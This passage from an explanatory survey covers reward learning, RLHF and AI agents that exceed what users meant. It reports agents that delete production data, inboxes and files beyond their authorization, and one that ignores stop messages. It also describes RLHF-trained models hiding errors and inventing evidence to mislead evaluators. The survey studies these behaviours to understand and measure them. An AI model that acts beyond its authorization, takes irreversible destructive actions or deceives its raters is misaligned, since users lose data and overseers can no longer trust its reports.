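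The paper's main example has three states. The ordinary state gives a reward of 0. Each time the agent tries to leave that state, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a reward of M, and then it returns to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the ordinary or intermediate state indefinitely. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

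Let ε be 0.1 and M be 20. The best policy is to always move on. A round then takes 12 steps on average, ten of them in the ordinary state, and the agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or 1.58 per step. The worst policy is to reach the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

The value of a state includes the rewards that it leads to. An agent in the intermediate state has skipped an average of ten steps of waiting, each worth 1.58, so the state is worth 15.8 more than the ordinary one even though its own reward is negative. Now suppose the agent's proxy is 80 per cent reward and 20 per cent value:

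| State | Real reward | Value relative to the ordinary state | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 15.8 | 2.4 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.4 | 19.7 |

The goal still has by far the highest proxy reward, but the agent can collect 2.4 per step by staying in the intermediate state and only 1.8 on average by going round. It therefore stays, which is the worst policy by the human's standard.

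With these numbers, the agent goes wrong once value makes up more than about 17 per cent of the proxy. If ε is 0.01 and M is 1,000, about 1 per cent is enough for it to go wrong. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

Their Theorem 3 shows that standard reward learning can completely mistake value for reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state, and prefer the step that leaves the agent better placed for the future. The learning method assumes that they care only about immediate reward, so with enough comparisons to link all the states, it learns each state's value and treats it as the state's reward. In the example, the learned reward would be 15.8 per step for staying in the intermediate state and only 2.9 for going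 round. This time the goal doesn't have to be especially valuable or rare. With ε at 0.1, the agent chooses the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.12. If people compared longer sequences, the method would learn a mixture of reward and value.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could similarly stall the recovery of a patient who compulsively washes his hands. Holding off for a minute is a step towards recovery, but a therapist rewarded for each such step might never ask the patient to hold off for two, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would end.

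The mistake is most dangerous when the means are easy to repeat and the end is not. The danger also depends on how the method interprets people's choices. Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that a reward can safely reflect the future if it scores each action against the best one available. The best action then scores zero and every other action scores below zero, so staying in the intermediate state would score −2.6 per step. Such a reward would predict the same choices between single steps as the harmful one. The method in Theorem 3 cannot find such a reward because it assigns rewards only to states. Scoring actions this way is not yet a reliable fix, since Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly when the learned scores were approximate.

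### Judging by appearances

People who rate an agent's work often see only part of it. Lang and colleagues model a person who observes part of what happened, forms a belief about what happened overall, and compares the rewards she expects under that belief. A standard learning method treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything, so the reward it learns measures how good the agent's work looks to her.

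In one example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, software that runs programs on the chip. The person sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages so that a failed installation doesn't show up in the log. Installing only the drivers is worth 1. If the agent also tries to install CUDA, the total is 11 if it succeeds, −4 if it fails, and −5 if it fails and the agent hid the failure.

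Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. With normal logging, the agent averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. If it hides errors, it averages 3.0. But when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent stopped after the drivers. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 she gives a visible failure. Hiding errors then appears to average 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Normal logging looks better to her only if she puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

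A person's suspicion can also lead the agent to learn the wrong policy. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1. If the person is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to earn −4.4. An open attempt both earns and appears to earn −2.5, so the agent learns to attempt the installation when it should stop.

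The two cases illustrate what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation and overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and leads the person to overestimate the agent more than the best policy does. It shows overjustification if it leads her to underestimate the agent less than the best policy does, but earns less real reward. They prove that if what happens fully determines what she sees, any policy that RLHF picks over the best one, despite its lower real reward, must show at least one of the two.

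How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If one policy looks better than another but is worse, it must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate. This holds whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would not have this problem. If the agent always hid its failures, for example, the rater would infer from silence after an attempt that it had failed. But the agent's behaviour changes during training, and raters are unlikely to keep up.

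The developers could instead tell the learning method what the person sees and believes. In four tests with a simulated person, this led to the best policy three times, while the standard method never found it. Some ambiguity can remain even if the developers describe her beliefs perfectly. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the developers cannot learn from her feedback whether she would value the two differently. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for succeeding while ready to hide errors could fit all her answers, as long as it gives a correspondingly low reward for succeeding without being ready to hide them. For this reason, Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

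In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows the changes after RLHF in percentage points.

| Task | Source of the reward | Approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
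|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General user preferences | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Questions | Judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Programs | Two simple tests | +14.3 | +18.3 |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On questions with the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8. The models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

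Haste was probably not the only cause. The reward in the second row came from people who judged without a time limit, and it misled the later evaluators about as much as the general reward did. A reward model copies its raters' judgements imperfectly, so an agent can exploit the model's own errors as well as the raters'.

Even a careful rater cannot see consequences that have not happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. When customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real usefulness of their purchases fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant said two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

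When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before giving feedback, both satisfaction and usefulness rose. The simulation didn't have to be accurate in every detail, as long as the assistant could not improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably. This kind of hindsight only helps with consequences that appear before the feedback. For example, the owner of a deleted archive may be happy with her free disk space until she needs the records.

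### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Each of these problems comes from a wrong theory of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't learn from behaviour alone both the right theory and what people want.

A "planner" here is whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy, including all her biases. An agent that knows her policy has to split it into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function can be paired with any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

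For example, the disk owner always deletes logs and never touches the archive. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep the records | She picks the best option |
| To lose the records | She picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | She deletes logs whatever her wishes |
| To perform the act of deleting logs | She picks whatever is rewarding right now |

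An agent that believed the second explanation would delete the archive for her, thinking she had been trying and failing to delete it herself. Watching her in more situations would not help, because each explanation can account for everything she does. Asking her would not help either, because her answer would be more behaviour to explain, and someone who always picks the worst option would presumably give the wrong answer too.

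When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only two minus signs, so the second explanation is almost exactly as simple as the first. The programs for the last two explanations contain little more than a description of what she does.

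A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This can be argued but not proved, because nobody has formally defined a realistic account. Even if realistic accounts were not more complex, simplicity would still not distinguish her wishes from their opposite.

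Armstrong and Mindermann think this problem may be solvable, because people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone, and an agent could start from similar ones.

The agent may not need many assumptions about how a person's choices relate to what she wants. In the doctoral thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) considers a person who chooses repeatedly between the same options and picks the best one more often than any other. An agent that copies her most frequent choice has a finite expected loss, no matter how long it continues. This assumption about the person is much weaker than noisy rationality, but it still rules out someone who always does the opposite of what she wants.

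Inferring a person's utility from her behaviour also assumes that she knows what she likes. Hadfield-Menell describes someone who has never tried coffee or tea and will enjoy only one of them. Enjoying a drink adds 1 to her utility, and making it herself subtracts 0.1. If a robot watches her first choice and then makes that drink every day, she gets an average of 0.5 a day, because her first choice was a guess. Without the robot, she would soon learn which drink she likes and get 0.9 a day. A better robot makes her a drink on the first day, lets her choose on the second, and copies that choice from then on.

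*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an agent can learn from a person who is still learning. It first assumes only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. In a repeated choice between fixed options, the agent can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is best. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values each option, because someone who settles on coffee may like tea nearly as much or may hate it.

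If she settles into noisy rationality instead, an agent can recover the whole reward function, because it can infer from how often she picks tea how close the two options are in value. Modest assumptions may therefore be enough for an agent that repeats a familiar choice, but not for one that faces new trade-offs. To decide about the archive, the disk agent has to know whether the records are worth more than 50 to her, not just that she likes having them.

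An agent that makes wrong assumptions about how a person chooses can also be worse than no help. Hadfield-Menell trained robots to assist simulated people who were learning which of four options gave the highest reward. One kind of learner usually took the option that had given the most reward so far and sometimes tried another at random. A robot with the right model of this learner raised her total reward over 50 rounds by 2.13. A robot that assumed she already knew the best option and only occasionally chose another by mistake lowered it by 3.95. Some wrong assumptions did no harm, since the robot trained for this learner also helped three other kinds of learner.

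The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore mostly right, since a few assumptions rule out the absurd explanations, but more ordinary errors remain. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may choose cigarettes more often than anything else, and an agent that assumes people usually choose what is best for them will keep giving him cigarettes.

### Signals that need the right code

A person who knows that an agent is learning from her may make choices to inform it. This can work very well, but only if the agent interprets her choices as she intends.

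Hadfield-Menell studies this with a set of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round, the person suggests a machine and the robot decides which one to play, but only the person sees whether it pays. Suppose she suggests the last machine played if it paid and a different one if it didn't, a simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift.

This is a mediocre way to gamble, because she keeps leaving good machines after a single loss, but it gives the robot perfect information about the payouts. The robot knows which machine it played, so it can tell from her next suggestion whether that machine paid. It can then use any learning strategy, and the thesis proves that the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the payouts directly. In an experiment with four machines, the pair earned 3.5 less than they would have by always playing the best machine, while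 the best unassisted strategy earned 3.2 less.

She could convey the same information with the reverse rule, shifting after a win and staying after a loss. A robot that expected the first rule would then take every win for a loss. Suppose there are two machines, one paying 1 in 90 per cent of rounds and the other in 10 per cent. The long-run average payouts per round would be:

| Her rule | Robot follows every suggestion | Robot assumes win-stay, lose-shift |
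|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Win-shift, lose-stay | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With mismatched codes, the robot wrongly infers that the worse machine is better and plays it almost all the time. The more efficiently it learns, the sooner it settles on the wrong machine. Hadfield-Menell concludes that such pairs of person and robot can perform arbitrarily badly, and can even minimise the person's utility, although her choices reveal a great deal about what she wants. The robot has misread those choices and in effect adopted the reversed reward function from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

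More information usually helps when the robot has the right code. In the thesis, learners whose early choices revealed more about the best machine tended to lose less with assistance (correlation −0.82). But the robot can't tell from a person's suggestions alone which code they are using. Simpler feedback has the same problem. One user may press thumbs-down because an answer is false, and another because it is true but too long.

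Codes are less likely to clash when the person's choices also have direct consequences for her. If she and the robot take turns playing the machines, shifting away from a machine that has just paid costs her money, so she has a reason to prefer win-stay, lose-shift. In a cooking task from the thesis, each action both informed the robot and contributed to the meal. When people chose their actions for both purposes, the pairs made the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time, averaged over robots with right and wrong models of the person. But someone who has to earn as she goes cannot devote every choice to informing the robot.

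## How often do current AI agents go beyond what their users meant?

People usually tell an AI agent what they want in a sentence or two, rather than teaching it through a long series of choices, and then let it work. Their instructions leave out some of what they mean.

Some of what a user means is lost because the request could refer to more than one thing. For example, a user might ask an assistant to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, forgetting that Alice sent two. Users also leave out what seems too obvious to state. In an example from *OverAct* (2026), a user asks a banking agent to check her balance. She would hardly think to add that it should leave her other records alone.

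An agent can also mistake access for permission. A user who connects her mailbox so that an assistant can search it has often given it the ability to delete messages too. In most software, an administrator decides in advance what each account may do, but an agent that acts on a written request has to judge which of the actions available to it are allowed.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents perform when part of an instruction is ambiguous or missing in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 fully specified computer tasks and wrote six weaker versions of each, leaving the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or unstated. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask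 questions. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full original constraints, so an agent could break a rule it had never seen. This makes the drop in compliance less damning, but the same thing can happen when a user forgets to state a limit. When a limit is unclear, the agent finishes the work, and the user may never learn that anything went wrong. She is more likely to notice an unclear goal, because the agent often gets stuck.

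An agent can sometimes discover an unstated limit by inspecting its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios of this kind, with hidden requirements such as privacy boundaries. The best model passed 48.3 per cent.

### Authorization scope

A task's authorization scope is the set of actions that the principal has permitted for it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were only promotions. She has lost nothing of value, but the agent still exceeded its authorization, because she had asked only for suggestions.

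An action can also be within the agent's scope and still reduce the principal's utility. If a principal tells the disk agent that it may delete anything, she has authorized it to delete her archive, however much she would regret the loss.

Most tests of agents check only whether the requested result exists at the end. If the user wanted a meeting moved, an agent that moved it but also cancelled next week's meeting could still pass. Some tests also penalise caution. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use in which the user follows a fixed script. In 322 of the 734 turns in the leaderboard's basic category, the reference solution takes an action such as deleting a file, sending a message or paying, without confirming first. A model that stops to ask fails the turn because the script has no reply.

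Users seem to care whether an agent goes beyond what they meant. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks, including drafting and sending an email to a professor. On average, the students rated the email task 3.7 out of 5 for success, but 4.65 for wanting the agent to ask before acting, far higher than for any other task. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the email task's riskiest aspect. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have let a person review it first. If many users expect this, a request can authorize less than its literal meaning.

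### Office tasks with traps

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a test that scores success and scope separately. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program replays every change the agent made, checks whether the result meets the user's goal, and flags any change not on the list, except trivial bookkeeping such as marking an email as read after replying to it.

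In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about an API timeout. The inbox contains one such email, and the ticket system contains an open ticket about the same complaint. The only authorized change is a reply to the person who sent the email. If the agent sends the reply but also comments on the ticket, the program records that it met the goal and made an unauthorized change. The program labels the change internal because nobody outside the workspace can see it. Four of the 11 models tested added this comment.

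Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The models met the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2 per cent. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorized change. The rate depended heavily on the type of trap:

| Trap | Example of an unauthorized change | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two emails fit the description, and the agent forwards one without asking | 38.8% |
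| Overreach | The agent answers a customer's email and also comments on a linked ticket | 11.0% |
| Mis-targeting | The agent replies to an older email or a look-alike | 7.8% |
| Cascading harm | The agent moves a meeting and sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

This table seems to compare poor representation of utility with unexpected consequences. In the ambiguous tasks, the request does not specify which email the user has in mind, so the agent has an incomplete representation of her utility. Mis-targeting and cascading harm sound more like mistakes about what an action will do. On that reading, incomplete representation causes several times as much trouble as false beliefs about consequences.

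But the program scores the rows differently. In an ambiguous task, the list of authorized changes is empty, so any change counts as a violation, even if the agent guesses right. In the other tasks, only changes missing from the list count.

The ambiguous tasks also have no goal to check, so the program treats the goal as met by default. This accounts for most of the 12.8 per cent, since 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal but included an unauthorized change were on ambiguous tasks. Without those tasks, the rate is 4.1 per cent (60 of 1,477 successful runs).

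The lower rows are a poor measure of unexpected consequences, too. SABENCH counts the changes an agent makes, not their consequences. The models also receive a full description of the mailbox, calendar and tickets before they start, so they have little opportunity to be wrong about the state of the world. The complaint task above belongs to the cascading family, but its unauthorized comment is hard to tell apart from the example of overreach in the table, because in both the agent chooses to do something extra.

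The high rate for ambiguity still suggests a real weakness. The system prompt instructed every model to ask rather than guess when a request was ambiguous, but in almost four runs out of ten the model made a change before asking. Even if half of those guesses had been right, about 19 per cent of the runs would have involved a wrong guess, a higher rate than in any other row. Models acted without asking in 10.6 per cent of ambiguous runs when the target stood alone, but in 76.1 per cent when it was part of something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring series of meetings. An average over tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose.

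On the unambiguous tasks, unauthorized changes occurred in 85 of the 239 failed runs (36 per cent), compared with 4.1 per cent of successful runs. Most of these changes were not signs of excessive helpfulness. An agent that replies to the wrong email, for example, both misses the goal and exceeds its scope.

To check whether users would agree with the program about what they had authorized, three volunteers judged 106 changes without knowing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six cases, the program had flagged a change that most of the volunteers considered authorized, so the test is probably a little strict. The volunteers reached no clear majority on the remaining 28 changes, which suggests that the boundary of what a user has authorized is often vague. *OverAct* claims to measure only the scope that a test derives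 from the user's literal words, not the scope that a particular user would prefer. The same caution applies to SABENCH.

Some models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they went beyond their scope. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1 per cent, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes least often, in 5.5 per cent of runs, but it also asked the most unnecessary questions, in 17.3 per cent of runs on unambiguous tasks.

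### Agents under pressure

Zhang and colleagues built their test, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped. They wrote each case as a contract that states the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the specific actions that would be out of scope. They then expanded these cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent. An agent can complete every task without overstepping, but no access control prevents it from taking the out-of-scope actions.

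The pressure may come from a vague instruction, an expired instruction still in the agent's memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 of the tasks, it comes from deliberate manipulation, such as a planted document containing instructions for the agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code there through the user's account and then reports the correct fix.

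Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one forbidden action in 19.2 per cent of all runs and in 19.1 per cent of those where it completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They started from known failures and built a temptation into every task, whereas many everyday tasks contain none. On the other hand, the test detects only the actions named in each contract, so it misses any other overstepping.

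In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure, agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs under manipulation and 23.5 per cent under ordinary pressure, so manipulation does not explain the result. Agents also did not reliably hold back when overstepping would do direct harm. In 91 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would do such harm and 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

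More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with agents overstepping in 19.3 per cent of runs at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. But the rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. If agents overstepped mainly because they had not thought the task through, more reasoning would probably have lowered both rates.

Overstepping also seems to depend more on the combination of agent and task than on luck. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every agent. In 24.3 per cent of these agent-task pairs, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run had an independent 19 per cent chance of overstepping, about 47 per cent of pairs would have included at least one such run.

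The agents could send questions to a simulated user, and in 31.8 per cent of runs they did so before completing the task. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and 21.6 per cent of the others. Asking was therefore associated with less overstepping, but may not have caused it. The agents decided when to ask, and a task that raises an obvious doubt may both prompt a question and be easier to handle safely. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but not for the individual task.

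Many of the questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where agents both overstepped and asked something, they asked only after the first forbidden action. The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It was always available and was instructed to refuse any forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading it. Experiments that instruct agents to ask provide better evidence. In one from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the instruction cut unauthorized changes by more than half in three models but also reduced the amount of work completed.

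### Do more capable models overstep more?

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, report much higher rates. Each of their 648 tasks has a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut that the user has not authorized. For instance, an agent that has all the information it needs to draft a follow-up email might still search a manager's mailbox for more. The six models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 2.9 per cent, but it completed only 26.9 per cent of the tasks.

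Cao and colleagues conclude that more capable models overstep more. Part of the reason is that an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. Among the six most successful models, size made no clear difference. A version of Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters overstepped in 45.0 per cent of runs, and one with 397 billion did so in 43.4 per cent. In AuthorizationBench, too, completion rates and overstepping were unrelated across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. A model apparently needs some competence to overstep, but beyond that, its training and the surrounding software may matter more than its capability.

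The high rates also reflect how Cao and colleagues selected their tasks. They tried each one eight times with two models and, unless a human reviewer intervened, kept it only if at least two of the attempts took a shortcut. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of all, 60.5 per cent. They call the result a stress test, not an estimate for ordinary use. The tasks did not generally force agents to overstep, though. On 86 per cent of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded while staying in scope.

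These studies all appeared in October and November 2026, but several of them tested models that were no longer the newest:

| Study | Some of the models tested | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Runs with a change not on the user's list | 15.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 | Runs with a forbidden action named in advance | 19.2% |
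| Cao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Runs with an unauthorized shortcut, most successful models | 43–61% |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Successful conversations with an unrequested destructive call, basic category | 3.5% and 6.0% |

Kovalenko and Redchych's figures are the lowest and come from the newest models, but they cover only destructive calls, and the leaderboard's tasks were not designed to lead agents to overstep. The nearest equivalent in SABENCH, the rate for successful runs on unambiguous tasks, is about the same, at 4.1 per cent. The gap between these figures and Cao and colleagues' is therefore probably due more to the tasks than to progress between model generations.

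None of the four studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which were among the strongest public models by December 2026. Kovalenko and Redchych had a $100 budget for commercial models and left testing Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 for later.

### What users report

Users' online posts show what they object to in agents outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, several of them devoted to coding tools. They looked for failures in how an agent had carried out a task, excluding service outages and tasks beyond its ability. A language model identified 4,367 posts describing 6,623 such failures. The paper's taxonomy, MANDATE, divides these failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

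Work outside the task made up 7.5 per cent of the reported failures, and consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent were complaints about agents that asked too often. The largest category, at 15.4 per cent, was agents that kept running without making progress. In another 13.0 per cent, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, so a more detailed request might not have helped.

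These are shares of complaints, not of tasks. People tend to post about what annoys or alarms them, and in a check against human readers, the language model found only about two-thirds of the failures. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each user saw descriptions of five categories of failure, and 14 to 17 people rated each category. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many raters had experienced it. Thirteen of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apology, but nobody in the survey had mentioned it before seeing a description. Five of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing a security control.

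The raters expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, including several that involve overstepping, such as bypassing security or taking consequential actions without asking. If they are right, complaints undercount some of the most serious failures. But people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern.

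Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used public records instead. They sorted 695 incidents from two databases into 12 types of failure, and some incidents fell under more than one type. One type is the boundary violation, in which an agent reaches further or does more than the user understood she had delegated. They found this in 261 incidents, including one in which an image tool lightened a student's skin after she asked for a more professional headshot.

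Boundary violations occurred in about 38 per cent of incidents, both where the user took part at every step (170 of 453) and where the agent led the work (91 of 242). The databases contain only failures that someone noticed and publicised, so the equal shares do not show that autonomy is harmless. Wang and colleagues argue that autonomy changes the form of the failure. A violation usually stays within one exchange when the user is involved throughout, but an agent working alone can spread it to other applications and people before the user knows about it.

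They describe a slower kind of overstepping as "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others. A user might connect her mailbox in March so an agent can find a receipt, and the agent might still have access in November, when she asks it to tidy her files. SABENCH cannot detect this because it does not cover memory between sessions. AuthorizationBench can only simulate it, by giving an agent records of earlier sessions before a run that lasts about five minutes.

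## What do documented incidents show about the two mechanisms?

For a few incidents in 2026, the public evidence is good enough to favour one mechanism over the other. The designers of a laboratory test know what they told the agent and what its actions would do, but after a real incident someone has to reconstruct both, usually from a victim's posts and press reports and occasionally from a company's own investigation.

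### An inbox and a missing instruction

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one in February. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", and had to run to the computer to stop it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, while Gizmodo reports that it deleted her entire inbox.

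Yue blames compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the agent software replaces the older part with a summary, and the model no longer sees anything the summary leaves out. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which she thinks removed her instruction to wait. The test inbox apparently never triggered it, so weeks of good behaviour there didn't show how the agent would behave after compaction.

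The agent seems to have been optimising for an inbox free of old email. A comment in one of its commands reads "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. So it had retained some idea of which emails mattered, but not the condition that she had to approve each step. This is poor representation, as in the case of the disk agent whose message arrived without the words "keep the records".

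A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may have caused the incident instead. Yue had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. CoClaw, a site for OpenClaw users, also notes that nothing public independently confirms her account of compaction. Under either explanation, the fault would be in what the agent had been told, so both point to the same mechanism.

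Neither explains why her messages failed to stop it, since she sent them during the deletions. Perhaps the software did not pass new messages to the model until its current run ended, in which case she also had no working off-switch.

The agent later edited a memory file whose contents survive compaction, as 3DTested explains. Yue's rule would probably have lasted longer in such a file, but it would still have been only text, and agents sometimes break rules they can read.

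### Two deletions that went further than expected

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. In April its founder, Jer Crane, posted that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blames both vendors as well as the agent.

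An AI agent was doing a routine task when it found that two credentials did not match. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, it fixed the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk), using an access token it had found. It seems to have been optimising to make the error go away.

The best-supported explanation is a consequence the principal did not expect. The Verge reports that the company had not realised the token allowed this kind of access, so its owners were like the principal who thought her archive was out of reach. The agent may also have been mistaken. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, and listed safety rules it had broken. That list is some evidence against a lost instruction, because it suggests the rules had reached the agent, but it does not prove that the agent had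 them in context when it deleted the volume.

In September, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 of his working files. Reddit no longer shows his post, so the fullest account is second-hand, in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"). The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten such tasks went well. The eleventh required the agent to rebuild a test copy that he called the mirror.

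The mirror contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the mirror, it followed the links and deleted the live files too. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, traces this to a clean-up script that the agent had written, which did not detect the links. The agent was supposed to delete only about 7,300 of the roughly 55,550 files it deleted.

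This is the clearest case of an unexpected consequence. The agent seems to have been optimising for what the developer wanted, an empty test folder, but it had a false belief about what emptying the folder would do. Reminding it to leave the originals alone would probably have changed nothing, because it thought it was deleting copies.

Both victims had some protection against losing data, but the action that deleted their data also destroyed that protection. PocketOS's recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. The developer used Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, but the script deleted those versions along with the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Railway had other backups of PocketOS's data off-site, and Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that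 Railway later restored the data.

### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a police department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant passages.

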